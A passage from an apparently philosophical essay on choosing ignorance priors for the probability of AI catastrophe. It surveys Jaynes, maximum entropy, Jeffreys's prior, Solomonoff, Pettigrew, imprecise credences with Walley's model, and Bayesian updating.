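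This requirement rules out two of Bertrand's three methods. Spreading the ends of the chord evenly around the circle, which gives 1/3, fails when the circle's size changes, because straws that land this way on one circle don't land this way on a smaller circle inside it. Spreading the chord's midpoint evenly over the circle's area, which gives 1/4, still works when the size changes but fails when the circle moves. Only spreading the chord's distance from the centre evenly passes both tests, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords matched the prediction very closely.

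Jaynes could predict how real straws land because his symmetry corresponds to a fact about the thrower. A thrower could get a different result only by producing different patterns on neighbouring circles, and nobody tossing straws from a standing position has that much control. For the same reason, card players can treat all deals as equally likely. If some deals were more common, the result would depend on the deck's order before the shuffle, and we would say that the dealer hadn't shuffled properly.

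Even for chords, the method may not give a unique answer. Drory (2015) argues that Jaynes's symmetries can be expressed mathematically in several ways, depending on how one imagines drawing the chords, and that each of Bertrand's three answers satisfies one of these formulations.

To apply the method to AI, we would need to swap "AI kills everyone" with "AI doesn't" without changing anything we know. We can swap the names "heads" and "tails" this way for a coin that nobody has seen. But swapping extinction and survival would turn our knowledge that humanity has survived every earlier invention into the belief that every earlier invention killed it.

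Jaynes's method does better with an unknown length of time. Someone who measures it in months should have the same prior as someone who measures it in years, and only a prior proportional to 1/t meets this condition. This prior gives equal credence to each factor of ten. Suppose again that the average waiting time for an AI catastrophe is between 10 and 1,000 years. The probability that it is under 100 years was 1/11 with a uniform prior on the time and 10/11 with a uniform prior on the yearly rate. With Jaynes's prior it is 1/2, whether we work with times or rates.

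If the yearly rate is constant, the probability of a catastrophe within 75 years is then about 55%. But the method doesn't supply the limits of 10 and 1,000 years, and raising the upper limit to a million years lowers the probability to 22.5%. Some limits are necessary, for the same reason as with the logarithmic prior on the size of the risk.

### Too many symmetries

Jaynes admitted he couldn't see how to apply his method to some problems. In one, a mixture of water and wine is known to be at least half wine, and the task is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. He suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer can stay the same under every change it allows.

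Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, proved that this happens with any quantity when all we know about it is that it lies between 0 and 1. The chance of an AI catastrophe, x, would be such a quantity for someone with no evidence.

We can describe x equally well by the chance of survival, 1 − x. If we know nothing about either, our credences about the two should match, so x is as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. But we can also describe x by the quantity 1 − √(2x − x²), which also runs from 0 to 1. Applying this formula twice gives back x, so this pair of descriptions is as symmetrical as the first. The formula turns values below 0.2 into values above 0.4, so by the same reasoning x must be as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4.

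Together, these imply that x is as likely to be above 0.4 as above 0.8, so x has zero probability of being between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument with other numbers gives zero probability to the rest of the range.

One could reasonably object that the second formula is contrived and that only natural descriptions should count. But this brings back the original difficulty, because someone then has to decide which descriptions are natural.

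### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed a method called *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a set of probabilities measures how evenly spread they are. To calculate it, we multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. The method is to choose the set with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know.

Suppose we know that a die averages 4.5 over many throws, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The one with the highest entropy gives a one a probability of about 5%, rising smoothly to about 35% for a six. The maximum entropy method can handle cases like this, where we know the possible outcomes and have some information about averages.

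With no information at all, the highest entropy belongs to equal shares, whatever the partition. The method can't tell us which partition to use.

Partial knowledge doesn't solve this problem. Suppose only AI that outperforms people at everything could cause a catastrophe, and we are 80% sure that someone will build such AI. With three cells (catastrophe, survival with such AI and survival without it), maximum entropy divides the 80% equally between the first two, so catastrophe gets 40%. If we split survival with such AI into two cells, catastrophe gets 26.7%. A more general version of the method lets the user start from a background weighting of the cells instead of equal shares, but without further evidence it returns that same weighting.

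### Jeffreys's prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys looked for a prior that wouldn't depend on how someone writes the unknown quantity. His rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how much we can expect to learn about the quantity from the observations we plan to make. People then get the same probabilities whether they work with the chance of catastrophe or its logarithm, which solves the kind of problem that the iron cubes illustrate.

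For a single trial with an unknown chance p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the prior density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). The density is highest near 0 and 1 but symmetrical, so the average of p is 1/2. If we treat the next 75 years as one trial, the probability of an AI catastrophe under this prior is 50%.

Now suppose that each year is a separate trial with the same chance of catastrophe, h. The same density applies to h, and the probability of surviving all 75 years is

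(1/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − h)⁷⁵ / √(h(1 − h)) dh ≈ 0.065

so the probability of catastrophe is about 93.5%. We can check this with the half success and half failure that Jeffreys's prior adds to real observations. The probability of surviving the first year is 1/2. After one safe year the probability of surviving the next is 3/4, after two it is 5/6, and after 74 it is 149/150. Multiplying all 75 fractions gives 6.5%.

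The prior no longer depends on how we write the quantity, but it depends on which observations we imagine making. Neither calculation quite fits extinction. The second assumes 75 yearly observations whatever happens, but nobody would be left to make them after the first catastrophe. If the observations stop there, a high h means fewer observations and therefore less information. The density becomes proportional to √(1 − (1 − h)⁷⁵) / (h√(1 − h)), and the probability of catastrophe is about 78.5%.

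| Observations assumed | Probability of catastrophe within 75 years |
|---|---|
| One, covering the whole period | 50% |
| One a year, stopping at the first catastrophe | 78.5% |
| One a year for 75 years, whatever happens | 93.5% |

Jeffreys's prior suits an experiment with a fixed design, such as a drug trial that will enrol 200 patients, because the researchers have already decided what counts as an observation. AI catastrophe has no such design, and the three rows describe the same future.

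### What explains what

Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference to whichever quantity explains the others, an idea that came up in the dispute about counting AI goals. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), he calls this a "partial solution" to the problem of conflicting partitions.

If a machine in the cube factory cuts each cube to a certain edge length, the length explains the volume. We should then spread credence evenly over lengths, and the probability that an edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. If the factory instead measures out molten iron and casts it as a cube, the volume explains the length, and the probability is 1/8. Huemer's rule gives a definite answer once we know how the factory works.

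The rule does not support the fifty-fifty argument about AI catastrophe. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on other things, such as the goals of AI systems and how people control them, so "catastrophe or not" is among the least basic partitions available.

Deciding which quantities are basic is harder. Suppose that a catastrophe happens if the difficulty of making AI safe exceeds the effort people put into it, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If difficulty and effort are the basic quantities and we spread credence evenly over each, the probability of catastrophe is 1/2. But if effort is the product of money and skill, and we spread credence evenly over those instead, the average effort is 1/4 and the probability of catastrophe is 3/4. Money and skill have causes of their own, so we could repeat this step with those causes.

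Someone who understood AI development well enough to find the first link in this chain would know too much to need an ignorance prior. For everyone else, Huemer's rule is mainly useful for rejecting bad partitions.

### Shorter programs

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff replaced the list of outcomes with a list of all possible computer programs. Each program gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis gets the combined weight of the programs that make its predictions. Simple hypotheses therefore start out more probable than complicated ones.

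Unlike Laplace's rule of succession, this prior can support the belief that inventions *never* kill everyone. A short program can predict an unbroken run of safe inventions, so that hypothesis starts with a positive probability, and a long safety record can make it likely.

But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose that on one machine the programs that end in an AI catastrophe have twice the combined weight of those that end in survival, so the probability of catastrophe is 2/3. Another machine might have a built-in instruction that makes every survival program ten bits shorter, which multiplies their weight by 1,024. On that machine the probability of catastrophe is 0.2%.

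A program that translates from one machine to the other puts a limit on how far their weights can differ. The limit doesn't grow as data accumulate, so the choice of machine matters little when we predict the millionth item in a sequence from the first 999,999, but we have no such sequence of AI catastrophes. Even if we chose a machine, nobody could calculate the answer, because no procedure can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly and nobody knows how to write humanity's possible futures as programs and compare their lengths.

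### Is indifference to blame?

Those proposals all try to repair the principle of indifference. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White argued that it doesn't need repair, because the contradictions arise before anyone assigns a probability.

His argument applies to the outcomes used earlier, where C is catastrophe, N is no catastrophe, and N₁ and N₂ are no catastrophe with and without AI that outperforms people at everything. Someone who claims to have no relevant evidence might say that the evidence supports C and N equally, and also C and N₁ equally. It would then have to support N and N₁ equally. But N includes both N₁ and N₂, so unless N₂ is impossible, the evidence must support N more than N₁. The two original claims are therefore inconsistent, even though neither is about probability. White concludes that one of them is false and that the principle of indifference isn't at fault.

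This works only if "the evidence favours neither" means that it supports both equally. It could also mean that the evidence doesn't allow a comparison. People often face choices like this. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music. A slightly higher salary for doctors may not settle it, even though the better-paid medical job is clearly better than the worse-paid one. Similarly, C might not be comparable with either N or N₁, even though N is more probable than N₁. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails.

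If White is right, people who put catastrophe at one half can no longer justify that number by saying they have no evidence. They have to show that what they know supports catastrophe and survival equally, and someone who prefers one third has to show the same for three outcomes. His argument makes the principle consistent, but it doesn't establish which of these claims is true.

### Avoiding the worst error

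The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defended equal shares differently in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2016), arguing that people who depart from them risk being more inaccurate than they need to be.

A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A credence p in AI catastrophe gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the catastrophe happens and p² if it doesn't. For example, a credence of 10% gets 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a credence of 50% gets 0.25 either way. Any credence below 50% gets more than 0.25 if the catastrophe happens, and any credence above 50% gets more than 0.25 if it doesn't. A credence of 50% therefore has the smallest worst-case penalty.

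The penalty measures only inaccuracy, so a false alarm counts as much as a missed extinction. The argument isn't about taking precautions.

With more cells, equal probabilities still have the best worst case. Their penalty is the same whichever cell turns out to be true, and Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives a short proof that any other probabilities do worse in at least one case. Any alternative therefore has a worse worst case. The proof covers squared error and every other measure of inaccuracy on which each set of probabilities has the lowest expected penalty when that expectation is calculated using those same probabilities.

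But the result takes the partition as given. Suppose the cells are catastrophe (C) and two kinds of survival (N₁ and N₂), and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors for all three. Giving each cell 1/3 leads to a penalty of 0.67 whatever happens. Keeping catastrophe at 1/2 and giving each kind of survival 1/4 leads to a penalty of 0.375 if there is a catastrophe and 0.875 if there isn't. The argument that favoured 1/2 for catastrophe when there were two cells now favours 1/3. In 2016 Pettigrew used the finest partition that a person's concepts allow. On that view, a person who learns a new way to divide the future must have a different prior, even if they learn nothing about which future is likely.

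The argument also assumes that people should care only about the worst case. According to *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017), Pettigrew gave no argument for this and suggested that it was a "normative bedrock". He has since dropped the requirement, and his later work allows people to give some weight to how accurate they would be in the best case. With two cells, anyone who gives the best case a weight of up to one half should still choose equal shares. Someone who gives it a weight of 3/4 can choose a credence in catastrophe of either 3/4 or 1/4. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, a review of Pettigrew's finished book, Babic (2025) notes that every prior is permitted by some attitude to this kind of risk.

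Equal shares over the finest partition also make it impossible to learn from experience, as Myrvold (2017) argues in *Learning is a Risky Business*. Suppose we will test ten AI systems and each will either behave well or misbehave. The principle gives equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of results. If the first nine systems misbehave, two sequences remain and they are still equally likely, so the probability that the tenth misbehaves is 1/2, just as it was before any tests. Laplace's rule gives 10/11 because it treats the possible *rates* of misbehaviour, rather than the sequences, as equally likely.

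Pettigrew's 2016 argument gives a definite starting probability when the list of possibilities is already fixed, the person wants to avoid the worst error and there is no pattern to learn, as with a single prize in one of ten sealed boxes. People who disagree about AI catastrophe don't agree on that list, and most of them hope to learn from how AI systems behave.

### Ignorance without probabilities

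White thought it absurd that the evidence could support N no more than N₁. Norton accepts this for someone who is completely ignorant. In his account, that person has the same degree of belief, I, in every claim that could be either true or false, however broad or narrow. "AI catastrophe", "no AI catastrophe" and "AI catastrophe in the 2030s" all get I. These degrees don't have to add up to anything, so dividing an outcome can't produce a contradiction.

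Norton supports this with a story about two code books. Someone is about to send us a coded message, and in the first book code 6 stands for the claim "sea". We then learn that the sender is using the second book, in which each code stands for the opposite of its meaning in the first, so code 6 now stands for "not sea". If we know nothing about the matter, this shouldn't change how strongly we believe what code 6 stands for, so we should believe "sea" and "not sea" equally.

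So far, each could have a probability of 1/2. But the same reasoning applies to the codes for "land and sea" and for "sea but not land", so each of those would also have to get 1/2. Together they make up "sea", which would then have a probability of 1, not 1/2. Norton concludes that the principle of indifference is sound and that the mistake is to assume that ignorance is a probability distribution.

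Some defenders of indifference reply that one partition may be better than the others. Norton answers with another version of the water and wine problem, in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. A uniform prior on the first ratio gives "more wine than water" a probability of 1/3, and a uniform prior on the second gives it 2/3. The two descriptions are symmetrical, so neither can be better than the other.

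Norton thinks that people can assign equal probabilities only when they know enough to identify the right partition, as they do with a die. An "ignorance prior" is therefore at best a prior for partial ignorance. In *Why Not Bayes*, a later book chapter, he goes further and argues that there are no universal rules for inductive inference.

A drawback of Norton's account is that someone whose only degree of belief is I can't work out whether a bet at ten to one is fair, and has no probability to multiply when an estimate has several stages. The account also fits AI poorly, because hardly anyone is completely ignorant about it. It fits Alexander's bloxors example better, but Norton's answer there differs from Alexander's. Norton's view is that "bloxors are greeblic" and its denial deserve equal belief, but that this belief isn't 50%.

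### No required starting point

*Subjective Bayesians* keep probabilities but give up looking for the one right prior. They require people's credences to obey the rules of probability and to be updated correctly on new evidence. Moderate subjective Bayesians add the *Principal Principle*, that people should match their credences to the chances they know. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 60% in heads.

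James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson argue that anyone who accepts the Principal Principle is already committed to indifference. If they were right, moderate subjective Bayesians would have to start from equal probabilities. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) argues that they are wrong and that the moderate position is consistent.

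Pettigrew's later view is also permissive. In his 2021 draft he describes his six-year-old godson, who knew only the names of the three candidates in the 2020 American presidential election. The boy could give each candidate a probability of 1/3. He could also give 1/2 to Joe Biden winning and 1/2 to Biden losing, and then divide the second half between Donald Trump and Jo Jorgensen. Pettigrew once held that the boy had to give each candidate 1/3. He now thinks rationality permits either assignment, along with many others.

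For AI catastrophe, this permits any starting credence, which many people find too generous. Babic raises the case of someone who starts nearly certain of a wild conspiracy theory, follows the rules perfectly and remains nearly certain. Pettigrew answers that acting on such a belief may still be wrong for practical reasons, but Babic wanted him to say more about the belief itself. The same worry applies to someone who starts with a credence of 99.99% or 0.01% in AI catastrophe.

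The subjective view does correct an imbalance in Alexander's rule, which requires an argument only from people who depart from 50%. If no prior is compulsory, neither a person who starts at 50% nor one who starts at 5% has made a mistake by starting there, and neither can claim that ignorance requires their number.

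## Is it better to give a range than a number?

If ignorance doesn't require any particular starting number, perhaps someone asked for the probability of AI catastrophe needn't give a single number. They could say "between 5% and 60%" and decline to be more exact. Philosophers and statisticians call this an *imprecise credence*.

Not every range expresses an imprecise credence. When Hinton gives 10 to 20%, he may have a single credence of about 15% and be unsure of it, or he may want to stop listeners from taking one figure too seriously. A person with an imprecise credence of 5 to 60% has no single figure in mind. They think a catastrophe is more likely than a 1-in-50 event and less likely than a 9-in-10 event, but have no opinion on whether it is more or less likely than a 1-in-3 event.

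### A committee of probabilities

The usual model gives a person many sets of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares them to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for every outcome and follows the ordinary rules of probability, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. The lowest probability any member gives to an outcome is its *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*. If the members' probabilities for catastrophe run from 5% to 60%, those for survival run from 40% to 95%.

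A range can be pictured as a committee whose members each assign their own probabilities. To represent complete ignorance, we include every possible member, which makes the range for catastrophe 0 to 100%. The range is the same for survival, for survival without superhuman AI, for a catastrophe in the 2030s, and for anything else that might or might not happen. Dividing the outcomes differently changes none of these ranges. The committee can include one member who puts catastrophe at 1/2 and another who puts it at 1/3, whereas a single credence can't be both.

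As *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains, the statistician Peter Walley proved that this is the only consistent way to meet two requirements. All outcomes must be treated alike, and an event's probability must not depend on the list of outcomes in which it appears. Giving every outcome an equal probability meets only the first. The result resembles Norton's view that a completely ignorant person believes every open claim to the same degree, except that each committee member still has ordinary probabilities to calculate with.

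A range can also show how much evidence someone has. The principle of indifference gives a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and to a coin that nobody has tossed. On the imprecise view, the tested coin gets a narrow range around 50%, and the untested one gets 0 to 100%.

### Walley's model

A range of 0 to 100% doesn't help anyone who has to make a forecast. In 1996 Walley proposed the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which starts with that range and narrows it as cases come in.

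Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, whereas Walley adds s imaginary cases and leaves open how they turned out. If a committee member counts a fraction t of them as occurrences, then after k real occurrences in n trials that member's probability of an occurrence on the next trial is (k + st)/(n + s). Members' values of t vary between 0 and 1, so their probabilities range from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). The width of this range is s/(n + s), which is 1 before any trials and falls to half after s trials.

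Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives Walley's example of a bag of marbles. Someone draws six marbles, which are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next one is red is between 1/8 and 3/8. The many-colour version of Laplace's rule adds one imaginary marble for each colour on the list, so its answer depends on the list:

- With "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 2/8, or 25%.
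- With ten colours, it is 2/16, or 12.5%.
- With ten shades of red and one entry for everything else, it is 11/17, or 65%.

Walley's range is the same for all three lists, because the number of imaginary marbles stays at two however many colours someone names.

The table applies his formulas to the past cases people compare with AI. These include Alexander's hundred inventions and his twelve species, assuming that the successor caused either three or all twelve of the extinctions.

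| Cases in the class | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 0 catastrophes in 10 trials | 0–9.1% | 0–16.7% | 0–50% |
| 0 catastrophes in 100 trials | 0–1.0% | 0–2.0% | 0–9.1% |
| 3 catastrophes in 12 trials | 23.1–30.8% | 21.4–35.7% | 13.6–59.1% |
| 12 catastrophes in 12 trials | 92.3–100% | 85.7–100% | 54.5–100% |

The model gives no rule for choosing a row. With s = 2, the ranges for the hundred inventions and the twelve species don't overlap, so a person who picks the wrong class gets a narrow range in the wrong place. A person who can't choose between the classes could include both committees, but the members' probabilities would then run from 0 to 100% again.

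The value of s must also be chosen, and Bernard recommends 1 or 2, which is large enough to cover several of the usual ignorance priors and small enough for the data to matter. As s approaches 0, the answer approaches the raw frequency, so after a hundred safe inventions, the next one would have no chance of killing anybody. With a very large s, the data hardly matter. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which is about single causes that disable several components at once, concludes that s = 2 makes people learn too fast when they have counted no cases. The hundred inventions also include no cases, so an upper limit of 2% may be too low.

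Even if the limit is right, it covers only one invention. With s = 2, the probability that at least one of the *next* hundred inventions kills everyone is between 0 and 75%. Laplace's rule gave about 50% for the same question.

### Why a fully open range never narrows

Someone who starts with every possible committee member can't learn from evidence in the usual way. Suppose we observe something ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. This multiplies every member's odds by ten. A member who said 1% now says about 9%, but one who said 0.1% now says about 1%, and the same happens all along the range. The members at 0 and 100% don't move, so the range is still 0 to 100%. Stronger evidence would also leave it unchanged.

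Walley accepted this and thought it appropriate for complete ignorance, which he considered a rather trivial state of mind. His own model avoids the problem by using priors that assign different probabilities to the next case but give those starting probabilities the same weight, so their predictions converge as data accumulate. But the model doesn't represent complete ignorance. With s = 2, every prior assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two cases turning out alike, which is a definite assumption about how regular the world is.

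Piatti and colleagues found that even this model can fail if people sometimes record a case wrongly, however rarely. Some committee members are almost certain that a more intelligent species never wipes out its predecessor. A single recorded case would force them to change their minds if the records were perfect, but if the records could be wrong, they can attribute every recorded case to error, and the lower probability stays at 0. Members who are almost certain of the opposite can dismiss the exceptions in the same way. The range of 86 to 100% for Alexander's species therefore requires a certainty about what killed *Homo habilis* that nobody has.

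One remedy is to exclude the most extreme probabilities from the start. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues that nobody's credence should cover the whole range from 0 to 1, because such a range blocks learning and conflicts with obvious comparisons. For example, we should be more confident of drawing a green marble from an urn that holds only green ones than of an AI catastrophe, but a range that includes 1 leaves open that the catastrophe is just as certain.

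If the range starts at 1 to 99% instead, the same evidence moves it to between 9% and 99.9%. But the result now depends on where the range began. Raising the lower end to 50% takes evidence 99 times as likely with catastrophe as without it if that end was at 1%, and 9,999 times as likely if it was at 0.01%. An ignorant person has no more basis for choosing between these starting points than for choosing where a logarithmic prior should begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another idea, dismissing members who had considered the evidence extremely unlikely, but says it still needs working out. Vallinder suggests in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is quite general.

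### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against imprecise credences is about how people would act on them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would have a single probability that the next object is toothpaste, though he grants that it is natural to answer with a range, such as 10 to 80%.

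He offers two bets on the same event, one right after the other, and announces both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake.

A person with a single credence who cares only about money won't make the mistake of refusing both bets. Bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%, and every probability is below 60% or above 40%. For someone whose credence is 10 to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range but not at others. If that makes a bet optional, this person may refuse A and then refuse B.

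Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. One rule has people bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 45%, but anyone who objects to an exact credence should object to exact betting odds too. Another narrows the range to 60 to 80% once a person refuses bet A, but then a person could become confident of rain just by putting on a raincoat. Another requires people to make choices that fit together over time, but Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same choice about bet B whether or not anyone offered bet A earlier.

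Elga also listed a cautious rule among those that allow a person to refuse both bets, but this was a mistake. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. Under it, a person judges each option by the committee member who expects least from it. A person with a range of 10 to 80% who refuses bet A will also refuse B, because the member at 10% expects to lose $7.50 on it. If the person accepts A, adding B makes the $5 certain. Someone who looks ahead will therefore accept both. Chandler (2014) made a similar point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Elga acknowledged it in an erratum. His claim that no rule would work was too strong, though the dispute continues because this rule has odd consequences in other decisions. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 forum post named after Elga's paper, still used his argument to dismiss the view that impartial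 altruists have no reason to prefer any action to another.

Even if every rule for acting on imprecise credences failed, that wouldn't show that someone who has watched the stranger empty half his bag has enough evidence for an exact number.

### White's painted coin

Roger White raised a different problem, about belief alone. Suppose a friend knows whether bloxors are greeblic. The friend paints over both faces of a fair coin so that we can't tell which side is heads, then writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. Before the toss, our credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with "bloxors are greeblic" facing up.

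The coin has landed heads if that sentence is true and tails if it is false. Our credence in heads should therefore now equal our credence that bloxors are greeblic. If that credence was the range 0 to 100%, our credence in heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the same range. The same would have happened if "bloxors are not greeblic" had been facing up. White finds it absurd that we can know before the toss that looking at the coin will leave us with no idea how it landed, whichever side we see. Someone whose credence in the sentence is 1/2 avoids this, because their credence in heads stays at 1/2.

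Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the sentence on the coin is relevant. Someone 90% sure that bloxors are greeblic should become 90% sure of heads on seeing it, and someone 10% sure should drop to 10%. If we don't know what to think about bloxors, we can't tell whether the sentence is evidence for heads or for tails. The committee's range is also the same whichever sentence comes up, but its members' answers are not, since a member who would say 90% after one sentence would say 10% after the other. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much wider class of theories allows people to lose opinions in this way as they gather evidence.

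These replies make the result consistent, but they weaken one argument for ranges. Our credence in heads was a single number before the toss and a wide range afterwards, although we had learned something. So the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how much evidence someone has.

### What does a bet on survival reveal?

In the May 2026 forum discussion about the map on which Greenland looks as large as Africa, the author said that people in deep ignorance shouldn't assign 50/50. The commenter replied that artificial superintelligence "either kills us or it doesn't" and proposed an imaginary bet in which the outcome doesn't affect the bettor. The bettor wins a billion dollars if the AI doesn't kill everyone and pays one cent if it does. The commenter thought refusing would be absurd and said that anyone who accepts has an implied probability.

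The author agreed that the bets they would take imply some kind of probabilities, but said they would be unwilling to bet near even odds and more willing to bet at odds further from even.

Accepting the commenter's bet shows only that a person's credence in extinction is below about 99.999999999%, since a billion dollars is 10¹¹ cents. To infer a single credence, we would have to assume that the person will take one side or the other of *every* bet, and people with imprecise credences reject that assumption. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and assume someone could still collect the money. A person with a credence of 30% will buy the ticket for less than $30 and sell it for more than $30. A person with a credence of 5 to 60% will buy it below $5 and sell it above $60, but can refuse to trade at prices in between.

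The bet is indeed a problem for a range of 0 to 100%, because that committee includes members who are certain of doom and would turn down the billion dollars. Nearly everyone would accept the bet, which suggests that hardly anyone is completely ignorant about AI.

### Should people give their best guess anyway?

Alexander defends single numbers for one-off events in his later post, which describes a process with two blindly labelled outcomes. He thinks a probability doesn't have to convey how much the speaker knows. We can say 50% for both the unknown process and a well-tested coin, and explain separately that we know more about the coin.

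A forecaster can show how firm a probability is by saying how far new evidence would move it. Under Laplace's rule, one more head moves a coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses from 50% to 50.5%, but moves an untested coin from 50% to 67%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds practical reasons for giving probabilities to events such as an AI catastrophe. Probabilities let people express their expectations with more nuance, reason without a clear reference class, and put their reputations at stake. A wide range puts less of a forecaster's reputation at stake, since a forecast of "0 to 100%" can never be wrong.

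Anthony DiGiovanni argues for ranges in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). He agrees with Alexander that "imperfect information still beats zero information", but doesn't think that this commits anyone to an exact number. His example is whether a campaign to pause AI development would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also hold back careful developers more than reckless ones. Even after a lot of thought, a person may be unable to say which effect is more likely.

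DiGiovanni argues that this isn't the same as a credence of 50%. Suppose the person gives some weight to an open letter calling for a pause, and its signatures rise from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. Someone at exactly 50% should now lean towards a pause, but someone who had no idea how to weigh the arguments would probably still have no idea.

DiGiovanni argues that even if this person would name a number when pressed, that number needn't be what they believe. Averaging the committee's probabilities doesn't single out one number either, because the average depends on how one weights them. For a range of 10 to 80%, equal weight on equal intervals of probability gives 45%, but equal weight on equal intervals of its logarithm gives about 34%.

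The record of good forecasters is a stronger objection. Their exact probabilities do better than chance in geopolitics, which might suggest that their guesses about AI contain information too. DiGiovanni answers that a range isn't a random guess, and that nobody has tested these forecasters on the far future. Both points are fair, but a forecaster who is good at predicting wars and elections may still know something about how governments would respond to an AI disaster, and a very wide range could leave out that knowledge.

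Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people, on reflection, would accept some imprecision, and that the only question left is how much. Most people would think it silly, for example, if a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. But it might seem silly because nobody can measure their own credence to eight digits, and that wouldn't show that there is no best number.

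Ranges also need exact ends, and it is hard to say why a range should stop at 60% rather than 61%. DiGiovanni admits this, but he thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a number and that the true limits of a belief are vague. His essay doesn't argue that our beliefs about the far future should be very imprecise, so someone persuaded by it could reasonably give AI catastrophe a range of 15 to 25% or of 1 to 90%.

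### Do ranges remove the effect of wording?

In practice, people who give a range instead of a number still show partition dependence, although in theory they could avoid it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, by Smithson and Segale, reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. Their answers moved towards an equal share for each outcome, and so changed with the number of outcomes the question brought to mind.

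Some people used the extra freedom to widen their ranges when the wording suggested one partition and the correct reasoning required another, so that the range covered both. For example, someone who is asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week might answer "between 1/7 and 1/2". That range includes the sensible answer, and the person asking can tell from its width that something about the question was confusing. Not everyone widens their range this way, so a researcher who asks AI experts for ranges would still have to try more than one wording.

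## How much does the starting probability matter once there is evidence?

Two people who start with very different credences in AI catastrophe can reach similar ones if they see enough of the same evidence and agree on what it means. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a credence, determines how much evidence they need.

The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it doesn't. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Then

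odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning it is 10 times as likely if a catastrophe will happen as if one won't. Starting odds of 1 to 4 (20%) then become 10 to 4 (71%). The table gives the results for three starting credences and four ratios. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against catastrophe.

| Starting credence | Ratio 1/10 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 99 | Ratio 10,000 |
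|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1/5 | 2.4% | 71% | 96% | 99.96% |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |

Someone who starts at 1/100 has odds of 1 to 99, so they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. If the likelihood ratio is only 10, the gap between them and someone who starts at 50% grows from 49 percentage points to 82. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the second person's odds stay 99 times the first person's. Their probabilities converge only when the evidence pushes both close to 0 or 100%.

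Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends using logarithms to judge the strength of evidence, because the logarithms of likelihood ratios add when the ratios multiply. Measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds, going from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Seven independent pieces of evidence as strong as Zoellner's single bit would therefore take someone from 1% to about 56%, but seven news stories about the same experiment would count as only one piece of evidence.

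### When different priors converge

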